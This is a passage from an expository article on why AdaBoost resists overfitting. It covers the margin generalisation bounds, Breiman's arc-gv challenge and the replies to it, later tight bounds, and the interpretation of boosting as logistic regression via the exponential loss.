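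- If the margin under $f$ is above $\theta$, the margin under $g$ is unlikely to be $\theta/2$ or less.

When the full vote is nearly tied, a sample of the voting classifiers can easily give the opposite result, just as a small opinion poll can miscall a close election. A large margin makes this less likely.

Each of the $N$ draws has at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ outcomes, so there are at most $|\mathcal{H}|^N$ different averages $g$. For any fixed $g$, the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta/2$ is a sample estimate of the population share, and the probability that it is too low by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. An average of $N$ values of $\pm 1$ has $N+1$ possible values, so only $N+1$ thresholds need checking. The probability that the estimate is too low by more than $\epsilon$ for at least one average and threshold is therefore at most $(N+1)\,|\mathcal{H}|^N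 e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$.

The links then form a chain. The error of $f$ on the population is close to the share of the population on which $g$ has a small margin. That share is close to the one in the training set, which in turn is hardly larger than the share of training examples on which $f$ has a margin of at most $\theta$. Adding up what each link can cost, and splitting $\delta$ over all possible values of $N$, gives

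$$\Pr_{\text{population}}\big[y f(x) \le 0\big] \;\le\; \Pr_{\text{training}}\big[y f(x) \le \theta\big] + 2e^{-N\theta^2/8} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{N(N+1)^2|\mathcal{H}|^N}{\delta}} .$$

The remaining choice is $N$, the number of classifiers in the sample. A larger sample matches the full vote more closely, but there are more possible samples of that size to count. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 training examples, a million base classifiers, a threshold of 0.5 and 99% confidence.

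| Draws $N$ | Cost of disagreement with $f$ | Cost of counting averages | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.071 | 0.120 | 1.191 |
| 106 | 0.073 | 0.272 | 0.345 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 0.832 |

Schapire and colleagues set $N$ to $(4/\theta^2)\ln(m/\ln|\mathcal{H}|)$, rounded up, which is 106 draws for the middle row. Substituting this formula into the bound gives the theorem.

### Where the number of rounds drops out

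The number of rounds, $T$, does not appear in the result because the proof counts averages of $N$ classifiers, and $N$ depends only on the threshold, the number of examples and the size of the base class. Counting the votes themselves would bring in $T$, since a vote with more members can take more forms. If one run of AdaBoost lasted 100 rounds and another 100,000, and both produced the same margins, 106 draws would approximate either vote equally well.

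The thousand-tree vote is therefore close to a simple rule, though it is not simple itself. Schapire and colleagues present this as an indirect return to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest rule that fits the data.

Decision trees that split on continuous measurements form an infinite class, for which there is nothing to count. For these, the same proof works with the VC dimension $d$ of the base class and gives a penalty of order

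$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{d\,\ln^2(m/d)}{\theta^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)} .$$

Ho (2014), in *COS 511*, notes from a lecture by Schapire, compares this bound with the older one. Ignoring logarithms, it has $d/\theta^2$ where the older bound had $Td$. A threshold $\theta$ of 0.5 therefore contributes about as much to the bound as four rounds did to the older one, and a threshold of 0.05 about as much as 400.

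Ho and Gradu (2019), in *COS 511*, notes from a later year of the same course, give another proof that makes the point about averaging more directly. They measure the richness of a class by its Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one assigns labels to the training examples by coin flips, finds the member of the class that agrees with them best, and averages that agreement over many sets of flips. The agreement of a weighted average of base classifiers with the random labels is the weighted average of its members' agreement, so it can't exceed that of the best member. Adding all possible weighted averages to the class therefore doesn't increase its Rademacher complexity.

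The added complexity comes only from taking the sign of the average, which turns even a value of 0.001 into $+1$. The proof replaces this jump at zero with a line of slope $1/\theta$ between 0 and $\theta$, and that slope is why the penalty depends on the threshold $\theta$.

### A vote that learns nothing

Schapire and colleagues also constructed a case in which voting does overfit. Each base classifier either predicts the same label everywhere or predicts one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else. This class has a VC dimension of only 2. For each of the $m$ training examples, the vote includes one classifier that predicts the example's label at that point and the opposite label elsewhere, and one that predicts the example's label everywhere. All $2m$ classifiers get equal votes.

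On any training example, the votes for the right label exceed the votes for the wrong one by two, so the training error is zero. On any other point, the votes tie. The combined classifier has memorised the training set, as the email-storing program did, and has no information about new cases. Its small training margins reflect this. They are all $2/(2m)$, or 0.001 for a thousand examples.

According to Schapire and colleagues, AdaBoost would slowly find such a vote if it had these base classifiers to work with. Simple base classifiers and a perfect fit to the training data are therefore not enough to prevent overfitting, and averaging does not always smooth out the classifiers' errors. The theorem's penalty is rightly enormous when margins are this small.

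### How loose the bound is

For large samples and a fixed threshold, the penalty approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ln m\,\ln|\mathcal{H}|}{m\,\theta^2}} .$$

With 10,000 examples, a million base classifiers and a threshold of 0.5, the penalty comes to about 0.32, close to the exact 0.345. Even if every training example had a margin above 0.5, the theorem would only guarantee an error below roughly one third. At a threshold of 0.05, the penalty is ten times as large, about 3.2, so the bound no longer restricts the error rate, which can never exceed 1.

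A million base classifiers is also a modest number. The logarithm of $|\mathcal{H}|$ is roughly the length of a description of one base classifier, and a million classifiers need only 20 bits each. The trees in the letter experiment had about 2,000 nodes each. Even at one bit per node, the penalty for 16,000 examples and a threshold of 0.5 would be well above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the experiment it was meant to explain, in which the test error was 3.1%.

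Schapire and colleagues called their bounds "too loose" for practical quantitative predictions, and said they begin to be meaningful with training sets in the tens of thousands. They claimed to explain the shape of the curves qualitatively. Theorists have since brought the form of the bounds much closer to optimal. Larsen and Schalburg's bound for finite classes is the best possible up to constant factors, and Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, gives a bound of the same quality for AdaBoost itself.

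The looseness of the bound weakens the explanation more than its defenders sometimes allow. If a bound above 1 that grows with the number of rounds is poor evidence that test error will rise, then one that stays flat is poor evidence that it won't. The 1998 theorem does establish that, with enough data and large enough margins, there is a guarantee that does not depend on the number of rounds. Experiments have to settle whether margins also govern the error at realistic sample sizes. The statistician Cosma Shalizi takes a similar position in *Weak Learners of the World, Unite!*, his 2012 review of Schapire and Freund's book on boosting. He accepts that large margins seriously reduce a vote's capacity to fit arbitrary data, but does not think the book definitely settles why boosting works.

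### Why AdaBoost produces large margins

The theorem would be of little use for boosting if AdaBoost did not produce large margins. Schapire and colleagues proved that, when the base classifiers have weighted errors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_T$, the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{\text{training}}\big[y f(x) \le \theta\big] \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t^{\,1-\theta}\,(1-\varepsilon_t)^{1+\theta}} .$$

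The proof extends the one for the training error. If an example's margin is at most $\theta$, then $yF(x)$ is at most $\theta\sum_t \alpha_t$, so $\exp(\theta\sum_t\alpha_t - yF(x))$ is at least 1. The share of such examples therefore cannot exceed the average of this quantity over the training set, which is the exponential loss multiplied by $\exp(\theta\sum_t\alpha_t)$. Since the exponential loss is the product of the $Z_t$, each round contributes a factor of $Z_t e^{\theta\alpha_t}$. Substituting the formulas for $Z_t$ and $\alpha_t$ gives the result, and setting $\theta$ to zero recovers the bound on the training error.

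Suppose again that there are 1,000 examples and that the weighted error is 0.3 in every round, so that the training error must be zero by round 80. At $\theta = 0.1$ each factor is about 0.956, so every example must have a margin above 0.1 by round 155. Guaranteeing a margin above 0.2 takes about 2,800 rounds. Rounds after the training error reaches zero can therefore still increase the smallest margins, which the training error does not measure.

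The factor stays below 1 as long as $\theta$ is below about 0.206. For any threshold under that value, the share of examples at or below it falls exponentially with the number of rounds. In general, the limit is

$$\Upsilon(r) = \frac{-\ln(1-r^2)}{\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}, \qquad r = 1 - 2\varepsilon ,$$

where $r$ is twice the edge $\gamma$. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2006), in *Precise Statements of Convergence for AdaBoost and arc-gv*, proved that this limit is exact. If the weighted errors stay within a narrow range around 0.3, the smallest margin settles within a narrow range around 0.206, and further rounds will not raise it beyond that.

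Larger margins may still be possible. If, for every weighting of the examples, some base classifier has a weighted error of 0.3 or less, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some vote gives every training example a margin of at least 0.4. AdaBoost may reach only slightly more than half of this. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2007), in *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function*, show that with a good enough weak learner, AdaBoost always reaches at least half of the largest minimum margin that any vote can achieve, but not always all of it. Breiman's algorithm arc-gv does reach this maximum, and its test results became the main challenge to the margin theory.

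### When the weighted errors creep towards one half

Schapire and colleagues note that, in practice, the weighted errors rise during a run and may approach one half. If the error were 0.45 in every round, the limit on the margins would be about 0.05 instead of 0.206. At a threshold of 0.05, the penalty was 3.2 with 10,000 examples and a million base classifiers.

Late rounds with small edges can also weaken an earlier guarantee. After 155 rounds with an error of 0.3, the bound guarantees that none of 1,000 examples has a margin of 0.1 or less. If the error then rises to 0.45, each further round multiplies the bound by about 1.005. After another 1,000 rounds, the bound allows up to 14% of the examples to have margins of 0.1 or less, though the actual share may be smaller.

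How fast the errors rise depends on the data and the base class. Two identical emails with opposite labels are enough to void the guarantee. No vote can give both emails a positive margin, and if each carries half of the weight, every base classifier has a weighted error of exactly one half. For less extreme cases, Schapire and colleagues left open when the errors rise slowly enough for the bound to remain useful.

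Small margins can be harmless if the base classifiers are simple. When Schapire and colleagues boosted decision stumps instead of C4.5 trees, the weighted errors were much higher and the margins stayed small. They presumed that the small margins did little damage because stumps are much less complex than trees. The penalty depends on $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\theta^2$, so halving the margin threshold $\theta$ is offset by using base classifiers with descriptions a quarter as long. Therefore, one cannot tell from margins alone whether boosted stumps or boosted trees will predict better.

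### What the argument assumes, and which overfitting it concerns

The margin explanation needs all of the following:

1. The training examples are independent draws from one fixed population, and new cases come from the same population.
2. The base classifiers come from a class that is simple relative to the number of training examples.
3. The weighted errors stay far enough below one half for AdaBoost to reach large margins on most training examples.
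4. The actual error depends on margins and base-class complexity in roughly the way the bound does, even where the bound itself is above 1.

Only the first three are conditions of the theorems. The theorems' guarantee is for very large samples, and using it to explain the letter experiment also requires the fourth, which no proof supports.

Schapire and colleagues inferred from the theorems that boosting can do badly only when there is too little data for the complexity of the base classifiers, or when the weighted errors become too large too quickly. Gradu describes a run with decision stumps on heart-disease data in which the test error was lowest at round 3 and then rose, but calls it atypical. One would expect such a run with a small training set and weak stumps.

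The theorem is most directly about the gap between training and test error. Once every training example has a margin above the threshold, the training error is zero, and the penalty is an upper limit on the gap. The theorem also removes the reason to expect test error to rise with every added round, but test error could still rise while staying under the bound.

The theorem does not compare a classifier's error with the lowest possible error, so it does not address excess error. It does imply that large margins are hard to achieve on noisy data. If one label in ten is randomly flipped, no classifier can have an error below 10%. With simple base classifiers and enough training examples, a vote with large margins on every example would have an error below 10%, so almost certainly no such vote exists. AdaBoost can then fit all the labels only with small margins on some examples, and the theorem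 gives no guarantee for those.

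## Does a larger margin cause lower test error? Breiman's challenge and the replies

The 1998 theorem limits the error of any vote with large margins, but it doesn't show that raising the margins makes a vote more accurate. A direct test is to build a boosting method that reaches larger margins than AdaBoost and compare the two on fresh examples. Breiman (1999) ran such a test in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* and concluded that the margin explanation was "not complete".

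### Arc-gv

Breiman described prediction as a game in which one player picks a training example and the other picks a weighted vote of base classifiers. The second player does best with the vote whose smallest margin is as large as possible, and Breiman's algorithm, arc-gv, converges to that vote. It differs from AdaBoost only in the weight it gives to each base classifier:

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r_t}{1-r_t} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t} .$$

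Here $r_t = 1-2\varepsilon_t$ is twice the edge, and $\rho_t$ is the smallest margin of the combined classifier so far. The first term is AdaBoost's vote, which is about 0.42 when the weighted error is 0.3. If the smallest margin is 0.2, arc-gv subtracts about 0.20 and gives the base classifier a vote of 0.22.

The proof that AdaBoost produces large margins explains the subtraction. Each round multiplies the bound on the share of examples with a margin of at most $\theta$ by $Z_t e^{\theta\alpha_t}$. AdaBoost's vote minimises this factor for $\theta = 0, which concerns only whether examples are classified correctly, while arc-gv's vote minimises it for $\theta = \rho_t$, which concerns the examples with the smallest margins. Arc-gv's minimised factor is below 1 as long as $r_t$ exceeds $\rho_t$, and a good enough weak learner can supply such an $r_t$ until the smallest margin reaches its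 maximum.

Progress towards the maximum can be slow. Rudin and colleagues proved the first convergence rate for arc-gv. If $\rho$ is the largest minimum margin that any vote can achieve, the number of rounds that guarantees a minimum margin within $\epsilon$ of $\rho$ grows like $\epsilon^{-(3-\rho)/(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho = 0.4$, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this number by about 20.

*How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (Reyzin and Schapire, 2006) describes how Breiman compared arc-gv with AdaBoost. He ran each for 100 rounds on data sets that included breast cancer, ionosphere and sonar. Because the theorem also depends on the base class, he pruned every CART tree to the same number of leaves. His clearest results came from trees with 16 leaves. The whole margin distribution was higher for arc-gv than for AdaBoost, but arc-gv had higher test error in almost every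 case.

Breiman also proved a new bound that uses only the smallest margin. For a fixed margin and a large sample size $m$, it shrinks like $\ln m/m$, whereas the 1998 bound shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln m/m}$. He argued that if the older bound was a reason to attribute low test error to margins, the sharper bound was a better reason to attribute it to the smallest margin, and that arc-gv should then have been the best boosting method.

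### Raising the smallest margin by linear programming

Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans had run into the same problem in 1998. They treated the base classifiers as given and used linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the vote weights that made the smallest margin as large as possible. According to Rudin and colleagues, AdaBoost's smallest margins were lower than this method's in highly controlled experiments, but its margins were larger overall and its test performance was often better.

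The smallest margin can rise while most margins fall. Suppose there are ten easy examples and one hard one. Classifier 1 gets everything right except the hard example. Classifiers 2 and 3 both get the hard example right, and each gets a different half of the easy ones right. With vote shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the hard example has a margin of 0.2 and every easy one has a margin of 0.4. Equal shares give all eleven a margin of one third, which is the highest the smallest margin can be with these classifiers. The hard example's margin rises by 0.13, each easy example's margin falls by 0.07, and the average margin falls from 0.38 to 0.33. If the hard example is mislabeled, the change has no benefit.

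Such a trade-off could explain Grove and Schuurmans's results and would be consistent with the 1998 theorem, which allows some examples to fall below the threshold. But it can't explain Breiman's results, because arc-gv's margins were higher throughout the distribution.

### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire repeated Breiman's experiment with 16-leaf trees and ten random splits of each data set. They ran 500 rounds because only after that many did arc-gv show clearly higher margins. The ocr17 data set contains handwritten 1s and 7s to be told apart, and ocr49 contains 4s and 9s. Depth in the table is the number of tests on the longest path through a tree, averaged over the trees.

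| Data set | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Depth, AdaBoost | Depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 2.46% | 3.04% | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 0.77 | 0.97 | 3.46% | 7.69% | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| ocr17 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| ocr49 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 6.70 | 7.39 |
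| Splice | 0.42 | 0.46 | 3.18% | 3.45% | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's finding held up on all five data sets, though the difference on the breast cancer data was only 21 mistakes against 17 over all ten splits. But arc-gv's trees were deeper, even with the same number of leaves. A deep tree makes some predictions after a long series of tests, so it can single out a few training examples more easily than a shallow one. Reyzin and Schapire concluded that Breiman had not held the complexity of the base classifiers fixed, and that the margin theory therefore didn't imply that arc-gv should have lower test error.

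They supported this by measuring how much worse the individual trees did on test data than on training data. The gap was larger for arc-gv on every data set, for example 4.1 points against 3.5 on breast cancer and 9.9 against 8.9 on ionosphere.

The differences are consistent in direction but small, and depth has little effect on the theorem's own measure of complexity. A tree with 16 leaves can have 9,694,845 shapes, of which about 1.5 million have a depth of at most 7. Removing that depth limit makes the class about six times as large, which adds less than three bits to the description of a tree. The tree's 15 tests take about 138 bits, because the digit images have 196 pixels with four grey levels each, which gives 588 possible tests. On ocr49, arc-gv's smallest margin is larger by enough to offset descriptions about 17% longer, while depth lengthens them by perhaps 2%.

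The ocr17 results are the hardest to explain by depth. The two algorithms' trees were almost equally deep there, and the gaps between training and test error were 2.0 and 1.9 points. Yet arc-gv made about 88 mistakes per 5,000 test digits and AdaBoost 48, even though arc-gv's individual trees had a lower average test error, 2.6% against 5.6%. A smallest margin of 0.95 means that the trees agree almost unanimously on every training digit. Trees that agree so closely may also make the same mistakes on new digits, which a vote can't correct. Margins on the training set don't show whether this will happen.

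Reyzin and Schapire also ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with decision stumps, which all have the same complexity by almost any measure. AdaBoost had lower test error on four of the five data sets, mostly by a little (6.28% against 6.38% on ocr49). Arc-gv's smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three data sets, but its average margin was far lower on all five (0.05 against 0.20 on ocr49). With stumps, arc-gv raised the smallest margins at the expense of the rest, as in the example with the hard case, so its higher error no longer contradicted the theory. Reyzin and Schapire left open whether any base classifiers of constant complexity would give arc-gv higher margins overall.

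### Which margins should count

In *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms*, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues thought Reyzin and Schapire's reply was incomplete for two reasons. First, Breiman's bound was sharper than the 1998 bound, so AdaBoost's better margin distribution did not answer him unless someone proved an even sharper bound based on that distribution. Second, it was unclear what made a distribution "better". Reyzin and Schapire had compared average margins, which do not appear in the 1998 theorem.

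Wang and colleagues supplied both a bound and a measure. For each share $q$ of the training set, let $\hat\theta(q)$ be the largest threshold that leaves at most that share of the margins at or below it. Their theorem gives, for every $q$ at once,

$$\text{error on the population} \;\le\; \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|}{m} + D^{-1}(q, u), \qquad u = \frac{1}{m}\left(\ln\frac{m\,|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta} + \frac{8\ln|\mathcal{H}|}{\hat\theta(q)^2}\,\ln\frac{2m^2}{\ln|\mathcal{H}|}\right).$$

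The function $D^{-1}(q,u)$ returns the highest true rate compatible with an observed rate of $q$, where $u$ is the allowance for chance. If an event never happens in $m$ trials, its true rate is probably at most a few times $1/m$. If it happens in half of them, the uncertainty is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The 1998 bound always included an uncertainty of order $1/\sqrt m$. The threshold at the best choice of $q$ is the equilibrium margin, and the share of examples below it is the equilibrium margin error.

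To test this measure, Wang and colleagues ran AdaBoost and arc-gv with stumps for 500 rounds on ten data sets. On eight of them, AdaBoost had an equilibrium margin at least as large as arc-gv's and a smaller equilibrium margin error, which the theory links to lower test error. AdaBoost's test error was lower than arc-gv's on six of these eight, equal on one and higher on one. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on nine of the ten data sets but the lower test error on only one.

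These results are strong evidence against the smallest margin and weaker evidence for the equilibrium margin. Many of the differences in test error were tiny, such as 25.5% against 25.6% on the diabetes data. The bound also can never be lower than the equilibrium margin error, which was above 50% in all twenty runs. On the letter data, with the 26 letters grouped into two classes, AdaBoost had an equilibrium margin error of 64.5% and a test error of 17.4%.

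Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, beat Breiman's bound with the same ingredients as the 1998 theorem. If $q$ is the share of training examples with a margin below $\theta$, their bound has the form

$$q + O\!\left(\frac{c}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{q\,c}{m}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{\ln m\,\ln|\mathcal{H}|}{\theta^2},$$

leaving out the term for the confidence level. The square root matters only when a sizeable share of the examples lies below the threshold.

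How much these refinements help depends on the sample size. The table gives the bounds for a million base classifiers and 99% confidence when every training example has a margin of 0.5.

| Training examples | 1998 theorem | Breiman | Wang and colleagues | Gao and Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.345 | 2.3 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.0049 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 |

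In this case, Breiman's bound becomes tighter than the 1998 bound only at about a million examples, and Reyzin and Schapire's training sets had between 315 and 1,000. The rates at which the bounds shrink therefore mattered little for experiments of this size, although both sides based arguments on them.

Gao and Zhou also proved a bound that includes the average margin and a quantity related to the variance of the margins. The average alone can't determine how often the vote is wrong. An average of 0.2 could mean that every example has a margin of 0.2 and the vote makes no mistakes, or that half of the examples have a margin of 1 and half a margin of −0.6, in which case the vote is wrong on half of them. But the average enters their bound only through a term that is never larger than $m^{-1.8}$, or about 0.000004 for $m = 1000$ examples, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a visible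 gain from raising the average margin.

### Raising every margin with the same trees

Comparing ensembles built from the same trees avoids the dispute over tree depth. In *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, Martinez and Gray (2019) used linear programming to reweight the trees in trained AdaBoost ensembles. They maximized the smallest improvement in any example's margin, while requiring that no margin fall. The smallest, average and median margins therefore cannot fall, so the choice among them no longer matters.

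In two of their examples every margin rose, but test error fell in one and rose in the other. On the ionosphere data, with 750 four-leaf trees, the margins rose by at least 0.033 and test error fell from 6.6% to 5.7%. On the Australian credit data, with 500 sixteen-leaf trees, the margins rose by at least 0.030 and test error rose from 11.1% to 14.4%. In the credit example the equilibrium margin also rose, from 0.236 to 0.283, and its error fell from 52% to 41%, so Wang and colleagues' theory also wrongly suggested that test error would fall. Neither result means much alone because the test sets were small. The change was one mistake in about 106 cases on the ionosphere data and seven in about 208 on the credit data.

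Martinez and Gray then tried 20 data sets. With stumps, the program could rarely raise the margins at all, so most comparisons were bound to be ties. With four-leaf trees, they compared the votes at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 rounds. Their reported error rates were lower with the new weights in 14 of the 80 comparisons, higher in 11 and equal in 55. Many of these ties also occurred where the margins hardly changed. At 1,000 rounds, the new weights gave lower error on six data sets and higher error on two, which mildly supports the margin theory.

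The clearest counterexample is twonorm, one of Breiman's simulated problems. At 1,000 rounds, the new weights raised every margin by at least 0.028, but mistakes on the 3,000 test cases rose from 177 to 198. The new weights also did worse at 250, 500 and 750 rounds, although these are stages of one run, not independent trials.

One possible reason is that the program gives most trees a weight of zero. It kept 90 of the 750 trees in the ionosphere example and 94 of the 500 in the credit example. A vote of fewer trees may average out less of their individual error, and the margin bounds don't account for that averaging. The experiments don't separate this effect from others, but they show that larger margins with the same base classifiers don't always mean lower test error.

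### Does AdaBoost maximise the smallest margin?

Several researchers had concluded from experiments that AdaBoost itself maximizes the smallest margin if it runs long enough. Rudin and colleagues had disproved this in earlier work with an example in which AdaBoost keeps cycling through the same base classifiers and example weights, and the smallest margin settles well below the maximum. This can happen even when the weak learner returns the best available base classifier in every round.

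To see why AdaBoost can stall, they used a "smooth margin", the negative logarithm of the summed exponential loss divided by the sum of the votes,

$$G = \frac{-\ln \sum_i \exp(-y_iF(x_i))}{\sum_t \alpha_t} ,$$

which approaches the smallest margin as the votes add up. Once it is positive, every round of arc-gv raises it. A round of AdaBoost raises it only if the edge is large enough for the margin already reached. With a weighted error of 0.3, the limit is the 0.206 derived earlier. Above that level, another such round lowers the smooth margin, even if some vote could give every example a margin of 0.4. (Boosting with very small steps can avoid this shortfall.)

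Rudin and colleagues used the link between edges and margins to run an experiment with AdaBoost alone. Each example was a random string of 800 values of $+1$ or $-1$, and its label was the sign of the sum of the first 51. The base classifiers were the 800 single values and their negatives. The training set had 300 examples and the test set had 10,000. In one run of 3,000 rounds, the weak learner always chose the best base classifier. In eight others, it chose the one whose edge was closest to a preset target. Higher targets led to larger final margins, and test error fell steadily as the margins grew.

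This experiment favours the margin theory most, since every run used the same algorithm, data and base class. But the runs differed in the base classifiers chosen as well as in their margins. Only 51 of the 800 values carry any information about the label, and a weak learner that doesn't choose the best classifier is likely to use more of the uninformative values. That could both lower the margins and raise the test error, without either causing the other. Rudin and colleagues noticed that the run with the best choices had a lower error even before its margins had settled, and attributed the difference to how well the weak learner chose.

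### What a tight bound would settle

Theorists meanwhile asked how much they could improve the margin bounds. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) proved the first lower bounds on the error in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*. They showed that for any learning algorithm, there is a population on which some vote has margins of at least $\theta$ on nearly all of the training examples, but the algorithm's own vote has, with probability at least 1%, an error almost as high as Gao and Zhou's bound allows.

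Part of their construction uses one very common point and roughly $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\theta^2$ rare ones, each with probability $1/(10m)$. Each point's label is chosen at random and then fixed. A sample of $m$ examples misses any given rare point about 90% of the time, and the algorithm then does no better than chance on it. Up to a constant, this is the largest number of rare points for which a vote can still reach a margin of $\theta$ whatever the labels are. Smaller margins allow more rare points and therefore more unavoidable mistakes.

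The remaining gap was a logarithmic factor. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025) sharpened the upper bound in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*. Later that year, Larsen and Schalburg closed the gap with the bound mentioned earlier, which they write "finally settles the decades long discussion" about how well voting classifiers generalise.

A bound is tight in this sense if no smaller formula with the same ingredients holds for every population. Such a bound is the best guarantee available from the margins, the sample size and the base class alone. It does not show how raising the margins on the letter data would change the error there, because most populations are easier to predict than one built from rare points with random labels. Grønlund and colleagues' theorems also cover only margins below 1/40, whereas the smallest margin in the letter experiment was 0.55. Grønlund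 and colleagues suggest that a lower bound might prompt researchers to look for explanations other than margins.

Even tight bounds do not reliably show which of two votes will have the lower test error. On the digits 1 and 7, Reyzin and Schapire's boosted stumps had a smallest margin of 0.06 and a test error of 1.10%. Arc-gv's trees had a smallest margin of 0.95 and a test error of 1.76%. A tree takes about 17 times as many bits to describe as a stump, but the square of the trees' smallest margin is about 250 times as large. A bound based on the smallest margin would therefore be much lower for the trees, even though the stumps made fewer mistakes on the test set.

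## Loss functions: boosting as a form of logistic regression

An example's margin does not reflect the size of AdaBoost's score $F(x)$, because it divides the score by the total of the votes. In *Additive Logistic Regression*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) found that the undivided score estimates half the log-odds of the label, which ties AdaBoost to logistic regression. Their account, which became known as the statistical view of boosting, also shows that boosting can overfit the estimated probabilities without overfitting the predicted labels.

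### Deriving AdaBoost from the exponential loss

The exponential loss, the average of $\exp(-yF(x))$ over the training data, appeared earlier as a tool for bounding the training error. One can also start from this loss and derive AdaBoost. Suppose the score so far is $F$, and the next round may add one base classifier $h$ with a vote of $c$. The new loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-y_i\left(F(x_i)+c\,h(x_i)\right)} \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, e^{-c\,y_i h(x_i)}, \qquad w_i = e^{-y_iF(x_i)} .$$

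The $w_i$ are AdaBoost's example weights before it divides them by their sum. If $h$ has a weighted error of $\varepsilon$, the round multiplies the loss by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-c} + \varepsilon\, e^{c} .$$

For any positive $c$, this factor is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is smallest, so the weak learner should return the base classifier with the lowest weighted error. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is AdaBoost's vote. Adding $c\,h$ to the score then multiplies each $w_i$ by $e^{-c\,y_ih(x_i)}$, which is AdaBoost's weight update.

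With a weighted error of 0.3, AdaBoost's vote of 0.42 multiplies the loss by 0.917. A vote of 0.2 would multiply it by 0.940, and a vote of 0.8 by 0.982. In each round, AdaBoost chooses the vote that reduces the loss most for the given base classifier, but it never adjusts earlier votes. Statisticians call this "stagewise" fitting.

Breiman was the first to interpret AdaBoost as minimising an exponential criterion, in his paper on prediction games, but Buja and colleagues call that paper a precursor of the statistical view, not its origin. Breiman worked with a training sample and a finite list of base classifiers, and his calculations did not show what the score estimates. Friedman and his co-authors showed this in a 1998 report by doing the calculation for a whole population.

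### Half the log-odds

Suppose that 90% of all emails with a certain description $x$ are spam, and write $p = 0.9$. If every one of these emails gets the score $F$, their expected exponential loss is

$$p\,e^{-F} + (1-p)\,e^{F} .$$

The derivative is zero when $p\,e^{-F} = (1-p)\,e^{F}$, so the best score is

$$F^*(x) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is half the logarithm of 9, or about 1.10, and the expected loss is 0.6. A lower score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.71. A higher score of 3 gives 2.05, because each non-spam email then contributes $e^3$, or about 20. All three scores give the same prediction, "spam", and the same error rate of 10%.

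Solving the formula for $p$ turns any score into an implied probability,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2F(x)}} .$$

Logistic regression also models the log-odds as a sum of terms, fitted to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This means minimising the average logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-2yF(x)})$. The logistic loss has the same population minimiser as the exponential loss, and the two curves almost coincide near a score of zero, apart from a constant. They differ most for bad mistakes. An example with a score of 3 in the wrong direction has an exponential loss of about 20 and a logistic loss of about 6. Friedman and colleagues built LogitBoost, an algorithm that minimises the logistic loss in stages.

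### Correct labels with bad probabilities

The population result assumes many emails with the same description, some spam and some not. In a training set with continuous measurements, each description usually occurs once, with one label. The observed share of spam for that description is therefore 0% or 100%, and half the log-odds is infinite.

Freund and Schapire pointed out in a 2008 reply to Mease and Wyner that driving the exponential loss to zero guarantees only that the training error is zero, which a classifier that has memorised its training set can also achieve. Once a classifier gets every training example right, $yF(x)$ is positive for all of them, so multiplying $F$ by a large enough constant brings the loss as close to zero as one likes without changing any prediction. The loss therefore has no finite minimiser on perfectly fitted data.

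AdaBoost's score grows in much the same way, because each round adds another vote. Suppose the weighted error is 0.3 in every round and 60% of the vote on a new email is always for spam. Spam then leads by 0.2 of the total vote, so its lead grows as the total does.

| Round | Score | Implied probability of spam | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.10 | 0.90 | spam |
| 50 | 4.24 | 0.9998 | spam |
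| 100 | 8.47 | 0.99999996 | spam |

If the true probability is 0.9, the estimate is right at round 13 and far too close to 1 by round 50, but the predicted label is the best possible one throughout.

In a comment printed with the 2000 paper, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu reported this pattern in real breast cancer data. The share of wrong labels hardly rose over a long run, even with large trees, while the exponential loss on test cases rose steeply.

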